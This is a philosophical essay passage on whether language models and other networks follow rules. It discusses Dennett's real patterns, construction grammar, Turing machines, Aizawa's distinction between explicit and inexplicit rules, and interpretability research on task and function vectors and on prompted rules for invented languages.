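*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) mentions a similar case, in which a small transformer could add five-digit numbers but failed on rare sums such as 77,778 + 22,222, where a carried 1 has to pass through several columns. Someone who knew only that the network nearly always added correctly would have had no reason to suspect these sums in particular.

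The rule and the heuristics can both be real patterns, and a deflationist can accept both. The rule is the better description for predicting the network's answers to ordinary sums, while the heuristics are better for predicting its errors or the effects of switching off some neurons.

However, compression alone doesn't settle how a network works, since the rule compresses the outputs of a look-up table just as well. There is also no fixed trade-off between brevity and accuracy. Dennett accepted that one person might prefer a short description with many exceptions and another a longer one with few, without either being mistaken. So if the property P in the deflationary schema is "R compresses the system's outputs well enough", someone has to decide what counts as well enough.

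### Constructions instead of rules

Some linguists think English itself is more like the heuristics than the rule. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) uses "rule" to mean a general pattern that contains only variables, such as "noun" or "verb", and applies regardless of context, frequency or similarity. It argues that speakers instead learn hundreds of thousands of constructions, which pair a form with a function. Some consist entirely of fixed words, as many idioms do. Others have slots that affect how we understand whatever fills them. "Ago" normally follows a period of time, so when someone says "three rest stops ago", we treat the rest stops as a measure of time.

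General rules fail in two ways in these examples. Some give the wrong meaning. A green cube is both green and a cube, but green tea is more yellow than green, and a green card matters because it offers a path to citizenship. Others permit too much. A rule that allows "tell him the problem" would also allow "explain him the problem", which speakers reject because there is a more conventional way to say it.

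This affects how researchers should test language models. One well-known test assumes that anyone who learns an invented verb, "dax", will immediately understand "dax twice". But "twice" doesn't always simply mean two times. To "think twice" is to hesitate, and "going twice" suggests an auction. Weissweiler and colleagues conclude that a model's failure to follow a strict rule may sometimes make it more like a human speaker. This is plausible for idioms and odd phrasings, but not for every failure. If people do understand "dax twice" the first time they hear it, a model that doesn't is less like them.

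The examples are strong evidence that a few general rules can't account for everything speakers know, but general patterns may still play a part. Weissweiler and colleagues observe that anyone who learns a new colour word, "simony", and a new noun, "blurk", has a strong intuition about what "a simony blurk" must be. They allow for this by treating rule-like constructions as a limiting case.

A construction can also count as a rule in a broader sense. "The phrase before *ago* measures time" accurately describes what speakers do, and one could add it to the kind of grammar Pullum prefers, which consists of statements about sentences. The disagreement is then about how many such statements English needs and how general they are, much as the past-tense dispute was partly about whether "add -ed" ignores what a verb sounds like. A list of hundreds of thousands of constructions is a very long description,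 but in Dennett's terms its length is justified if it correctly predicts enough of what people say and reject that a shorter grammar gets wrong.

### Whether grammatical rules are real

Mahowald has also defended formal grammar, with an argument that depends on Dennett. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) argues that language models learn a good deal of linguistic structure but do not replace linguistic theory. The journal published it with many commentaries, several of which disagree about what makes a grammatical rule real.

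*Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) argues that human language depends on a computational system in the mind that recursively generates structured thoughts. On this view, the rules are real because they belong to that system. The paper calls language models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and analyse strings of words.

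In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that this conclusion doesn't follow. A grammar can assign probabilities and still be recursive, and a system that learns from strings can acquire structure that isn't visible in them. The probabilistic grammar for aⁿbⁿ shows that they are right about probability and recursion. They agree, though, that only experiments can settle whether a particular language model has acquired such a grammar. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) objects to the standard itself, calling it unscientific to judge models by how closely they follow one theory of language.

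Futrell and Mahowald think that grammatical rules are real in the way beliefs are. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, although they have never thought about it, so probably nothing in their heads consistently corresponds to this belief. Ascribing it to them still helps predict what they will do. Similarly, a rule of grammar can explain at a high level how people or models use language, even if the underlying processes are messy and no single mechanism in a brain or a network matches the rule.

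In *The language of real patterns*, the philosophers Nefdt and Ladyman question this use of Dennett's idea. Their objection, as Futrell and Mahowald report it, starts from the Game of Life, a standard example of real patterns. In this game, a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, producing complicated shapes that seem to move across it. Futrell and Mahowald, by contrast, use a simple theory to describe a complicated underlying system. Nefdt and Ladyman also ask whether the patterns are in the language or in people's heads.

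Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs, another standard example, also have a complicated basis. This is a good answer to the first objection, because Dennett's test is whether a description is short and predicts well, and a description can do both however complicated the underlying system is. The reply doesn't establish where the patterns are. A grammar might compress the sentences a community produces without compressing what happens in any one speaker. Similarly, it might compress a language model's text without compressing the model's internal activity.

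In a separate paper, *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt argue that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of language because they can capture its modal structure, which is roughly what is possible in the language and not just what people have said. Capturing that structure is a higher standard than compressing a record of past sentences.

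In the subtitle of his commentary, Millière (2026) makes a stronger claim about the models themselves, that "language models implement algorithms to solve linguistic tasks". According to Futrell and Mahowald, he is sympathetic to real patterns but thinks the two of them underestimate how precisely researchers can identify the algorithm a model uses. They reply that the answers may be less clean than he hopes and that linguists may have to accept "shades of gray". They also warn that a very flexible method of analysis can find structure that isn't there, as happened when Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm to networks with random weights.

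The arithmetic studies offer some support to both sides. Neurons that looked like separate heuristics in 2024 appeared in 2026 to be parts of an orderly method for adding remainders, so Millière has reason to expect that better experiments will uncover more algorithms. But that method explains only one stage of how a single model answers a question about months, and that stage also seems to involve signals that nobody has identified.

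## Rules that do have a separate representation

Some machines work by consulting a stored rule. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that makes it clear how this differs from having a rule built in. A Turing machine moves along a tape of squares, reading or writing one symbol at a time. Its next step depends on the symbol in front of it and on which of a few internal states it is in. Suppose a row of 1s stands for a number, with 0s in all the other squares, so that 111 means three. If the machine starts in state 1 at the leftmost 1, these two instructions add one to any number:

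| State | Symbol read | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Move right | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Write 1 | 2 |

Given 111, the machine moves right past the three 1s, reaches a 0 and replaces it with a 1. Then it stops, because it has no instruction for state 2. The tape contains only numbers, and the rule for adding one exists only in how the machine is built.

Turing also described a universal machine, whose tape holds a coded copy of another machine's instructions and that machine's input. The universal machine looks up the instruction for the current state and symbol, carries it out, and looks up the next one. Suppose someone changes the second instruction on the tape to "move left and go to state 2" and adds a third, "in state 2, replace 1 with 0 and go to state 3". The universal machine will now subtract one from every number without being rebuilt. The universal machine's instructions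 for looking things up are still built in, because a machine that had to look those up too would face the same regress as Carroll's Tortoise.

### Explicit and inexplicit rules

In *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument* (1994), the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa uses Turing machines to distinguish explicit from inexplicit rules, which people often confuse. On his account, a system has explicit rules if they are among the data it stores, as they are on a universal Turing machine's tape. An ordinary Turing machine has only inexplicit rules. Its instructions govern what it does, but nothing on its tape represents them.

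The philosophers Terry Horgan and John Tienson denied that even inexplicit rules govern most human thought. They accepted that the mind contains representations with a sentence-like structure, but argued that only "soft" laws govern how these change. One such law is that people who want a beer and believe there is one in the refrigerator will go and get it. Some exceptions to this law are not psychological, such as having a stroke, while others are, such as not wanting to miss the conversation. Horgan and Tienson thought the list of psychological exceptions had no end, whereas most psychologists would hope to complete it eventually. They gave the example of a basketball player deciding whether to pass or shoot, who may take account of every other player's position and form, the time remaining, the referees and much else.

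Aizawa replied that no neural network could work as they described. Each unit obeys an exact mathematical rule, so every pattern of input leads to a definite pattern of output, or to one of several with definite probabilities. If the patterns have meanings, replacing each pattern with its meaning gives rules about representations. In his example, two input units indicate whether a dog is on the left or the right, and two output units determine whether to flee. The network's behaviour then obeys rules such as "if a dog is present on the right, start fleeing".

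This argument proves less than it seems to. Suppose two input patterns both mean "no dog is present", but only one of them leads to fleeing. Aizawa's method then gives the rule "if no dog is present, start fleeing or do not start fleeing", which has no exceptions only because it allows both outcomes. Horgan and Tienson also required rules to be more general than a list of inputs and outputs. Aizawa answered, correctly, that programming languages allow such lists, but a list of this kind is just a look-up table.

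Neither side's argument gives us a reason to posit a separate rule-entity. Even if Aizawa is right, the rules about dogs are inexplicit, and no unit in the network stores them. *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* similarly proposes that a network works by satisfying many soft numerical constraints at once but has abilities that hard rules can describe at a higher level.

### A test for a separate rule

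The universal machine's tape suggests what would justify positing a separate item. There are four conditions:

- *Location.* Researchers can identify the item and distinguish it from the machinery that uses it.
- *Transfer.* Putting the item into another context makes the system follow the rule there.
- *Independent change.* Someone can change the item without changing the machinery.
- *Coverage.* Changing the item alters the system's behaviour in all the cases the rule covers.

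The instructions on the universal machine's tape meet all four conditions. An engineer could make the ordinary machine subtract only by rebuilding its machinery, so its rule fails the condition of independent change. Tacit rules usually fail it too, because the common cause behind the system's answers is part of the machinery. An item outside the system can also meet all four conditions, such as a recipe card for a cook who relies on it.

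### Task vectors and function vectors

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it continues with "Yellow". This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the weights unchanged, so whatever the model gains from the examples must be in its temporary activity. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a single vector, or list of numbers, could carry it:

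1. They gave the model the examples followed by an irrelevant word, such as "Plum →".
2. They recorded the activity at the last arrow, partway through the layers. This was the task vector.
3. They ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the activity at the arrow, in the same layer, with the task vector.

If S is the set of examples, x is the new word and θ(S) is the vector, the hypothesis is that

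model(S, x) ≈ f(x, θ(S))

where f is the rest of the model's computation, which no longer has access to the examples. Across 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples present. With neither the examples nor the vector, they kept only 10–20%.

Hendel and colleagues also tested conflicts between the vector and the prompt. In one test, the examples in the prompt showed picking the last item in a list, while the inserted vector came from examples of picking the first. The model picked the first item 78% of the time. In two other such conflicts, it performed the vector's task 77% and 95% of the time.

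Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the components that carry this information. Each layer of a transformer has several attention mechanisms, known as heads. The researchers recorded each head's average output on prompts for a task. They then gave the model prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer illustrated the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the good prompts. The heads that did most to restore the right answer, averaged over many tasks, were the ones they wanted. In GPT-J, a model with 448 heads, they kept ten. The sum of those heads' average outputs for a task t is its function vector:

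v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), summed over the chosen heads h

Adding v(t) to the activity at the end of a new prompt often made the model perform the task. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, such as finding antonyms and naming capitals. It covers only questions the model could answer when given ten good examples.

| Model | No examples | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
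| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word *x*, it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of *x* 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

These vectors largely pass the test, since researchers can locate them, move them, and change the answers to many questions by replacing one with another while the weights stay the same. But a function vector doesn't work like the instructions on a universal machine's tape. Todd and colleagues found that adding one in late layers had little effect, and they concluded that it triggers a procedure the model already has. They compare it to a reference in a computer program, which identifies a function without containing its steps. So the model has a separate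 representation of which rule to follow, but the details of the rule are still in the weights. The words "copy" and "reverse" at the start of T5's inputs may have worked the same way.

If a vector spelled out a rule, someone should be able to change its parts one at a time. Todd and colleagues came closest to doing this by adding and subtracting vectors. To get a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list, they took the vector for naming the capital of the first country, subtracted the one for copying the first item, and added the one for copying the last. With the resulting vector, GPT-J was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it was given ten examples instead. For the antonym of the last word, the same method gave only 7%, compared with 25% with examples.

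### Variables in a large model

Yang and colleagues show what such a signal can consist of in Llama3-70B. Their task had two rules, ABA and ABB. An ABA prompt might contain "cat dog cat", "sun pen sun" and then "cup map", which the model should complete with "cup". The tokens were random, so familiar associations between words couldn't help. The model was right 95% of the time after two examples.

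To find where the model represented the rule, Yang and colleagues paired each prompt with one like this:

| Rule | Examples | Incomplete item | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cat dog cat, sun pen sun | cup map | cup |
| ABB | dog cat cat, pen sun sun | map cup | cup |

Both prompts have the same answer, so copying a signal that carried only the word "cup" from the ABB run into the ABA run would make no difference. But when the researchers copied the output of certain heads this way, the model's preference shifted towards "map", the word ABB requires after "cup map". Those heads were evidently carrying the answer's position in the pattern. When the researchers switched off the most important heads, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost none were left.

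The heads that predicted the next variable were largely the same ones that produce function vectors (the two sets of scores correlated at 0.82). On this task, a function vector may mean something like "the first item again". This is good evidence for a separate, movable signal, but it comes from one model and a choice between two very simple rules. Yang and colleagues also found that the signals kept some information about the particular tokens, so the variables were not perfectly abstract.

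### Evidence against a single portable rule

If a function vector were the model's only representation of a rule, it should be much the same however the model learned the rule. Todd and colleagues found some support for this. GPT-J's vectors still worked, though less well, with 20 other prompt layouts, but those layouts differed only in details such as labels and punctuation.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared formats that differ more: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. In four models, the function vectors for the open-ended and multiple-choice forms of the same task were nearly orthogonal. The researchers then looked for heads whose output depended on the task regardless of format, and summed their outputs to make what they called concept vectors. The top five heads for concept vectors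 and the top five for function vectors did not overlap in any of the models.

The table shows the effect of adding antonym vectors to a prompt ending in "salty →". The prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, and without a vector Llama 3.1 (70B) gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Each cell gives the largest increases in probability, in percentage points.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
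|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | Beginnings of French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts evidently encoded "begin with a bracket" more strongly than "give the opposite". Concept vectors generalized better but usually had weaker effects, and no single vector was both the most general and the most powerful. Concept vectors also did very little when the prompt contained no examples.

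Instructions and examples also produce different vectors. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In Llama models with 3 billion parameters, seven of the 20 most important attention heads for instructions were also among the 20 most important for examples. In those with 8 billion, only four were. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one. The two may therefore carry different information, although for some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much.

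Even the choice of heads for a single vector depends partly on the method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected heads by how far their output on a task differed from their usual output. For one task, only two of the ten heads it selected were also chosen by Todd and colleagues' method, yet vectors made from either set partly worked.

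The vectors may also be short-lived. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that a simple classifier could identify the task from a Gemma 3 model's activity at almost any token after the first example. But a vector that could transfer the task to a new prompt generally formed only at the token just before the answer. When a prompt combined several different tasks, that vector covered only the first. For two of 14 simple tasks, both of which involved counting colours or fruits, inserting the vector recovered less than half of the model's accuracy with 32 examples. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly moved activity at one token and one layer, so they may have missed more spread-out representations.

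*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector acts like one representative example. If so, the vector is still a separate representation, but even less like a statement of a rule. A single example fits countless rules, so how the model continued from it would depend on the model's existing dispositions.

Language models therefore often have separate representations of tasks, and these help cause their answers. The evidence doesn't support the claim that each rule has a single representation that the model uses in every context.

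### Rules written in a prompt

A rule that a user types into a prompt is clearly a separate item. Anyone can point to it, copy it into another conversation or edit it without changing the weights. But it may not describe what the model does, because the model may not act on it. Qwen3-32B, for example, was given a written procedure for addition and got most of its sums right, but it usually failed to carry out the procedure.

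In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested language models on rules unlikely to appear in any model's training data. They described features of invented languages in plain English and gave no examples of correct output. For every prompt, they collected 50 outputs each from GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a Llama 3 model without instruction training, and Qwen3 with and without extended reasoning. All of these are well behind the best models of late 2026.

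One set of prompts involved letter pairs that are rare in English. The researchers asked for an ordinary story, then for another after a prompt that listed the rare pairs, and finally for a story in a new language built from those pairs. The table gives the median share of the output's letter pairs that came from the list. For the last two models, the figures include any surrounding text that wasn't part of the story.

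| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, pairs listed | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Merely including the letter pairs in the prompt had a small effect, while the instruction to use them had a very large one in every model except Llama 3. The prompts were similar but not identical, so this isn't a perfect test of independent change, but it is strong evidence that the instruction itself was guiding the output.

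Another rule required a second, irrelevant verb after each verb, marked with the ending "-qw". In a stricter version, the extra verb also had to be unrelated in meaning and feel random. All the models produced some of these double verbs. Under the stricter rule, the paired verbs were less alike in every model, and the models marked fewer verbs correctly.

The hardest rules were for translating between two invented systems. In one, "-qw" marked the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future, but in the other "-jx" marked the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A model that copied the endings would get the tenses wrong. This task had about 15 requirements, and all the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did. A second task had about 17 requirements and used mostly numbers and punctuation, with no characters shared between the prompt and the answer. On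 a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally produced a perfect translation.

### What the written rule leaves out

All the models received the same written instructions for the second translation task, so the instructions alone can't explain why one model often came close and two made no progress. The rest of the explanation is what each model was disposed to do with them.

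Adding more text can help, as it did when Zimmerman and colleagues specified that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning. But the model then has to apply the word "unrelated", and defining it would only restart the Tortoise's regress.

Training can supply these dispositions. Davidson and colleagues found that function vectors from instructions worked much better in models with further training in following instructions. They could also use a vector from one of these models to steer the original model. This suggests that the original model could already perform the tasks to some extent, and that further training made it better at turning an instruction into the signal that starts the right procedure.

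### Physical items and rule-entities

A deflationist can accept tapes, vectors and prompts, because people can locate them and test what they do. An inner inscription is a rule-entity only if the sole reason for positing it is that a system follows a rule.

Accepting that some machines contain representations of rules doesn't commit us to abstract rules that act on machines. Aizawa mentions the objection that rules are abstract objects and so can't cause anything. He doesn't mind if readers take "a rule governs the system" as short for "a representation of the rule governs the system". That reading suits the universal machine, but the ordinary machine has no representation of its rule, so we can say instead that its construction makes it add one. If two universal machines have the same instructions, one on paper and the other on magnetic tape, we can say they use the same rule because the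 two tapes have matching effects. An abstract object would add nothing to this explanation.

A rule's separate physical representation does not bring an irreducible standard of correctness with it. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J the sentence "The word *x* can be understood as a synonym for" and added the antonym vector. The model produced the opposite of x about 53% of the time. These answers are wrong as completions of the sentence, but they are what the researchers wanted from the vector. The vector explains why the model gave these answers, but it doesn't determine whether they are mistakes.
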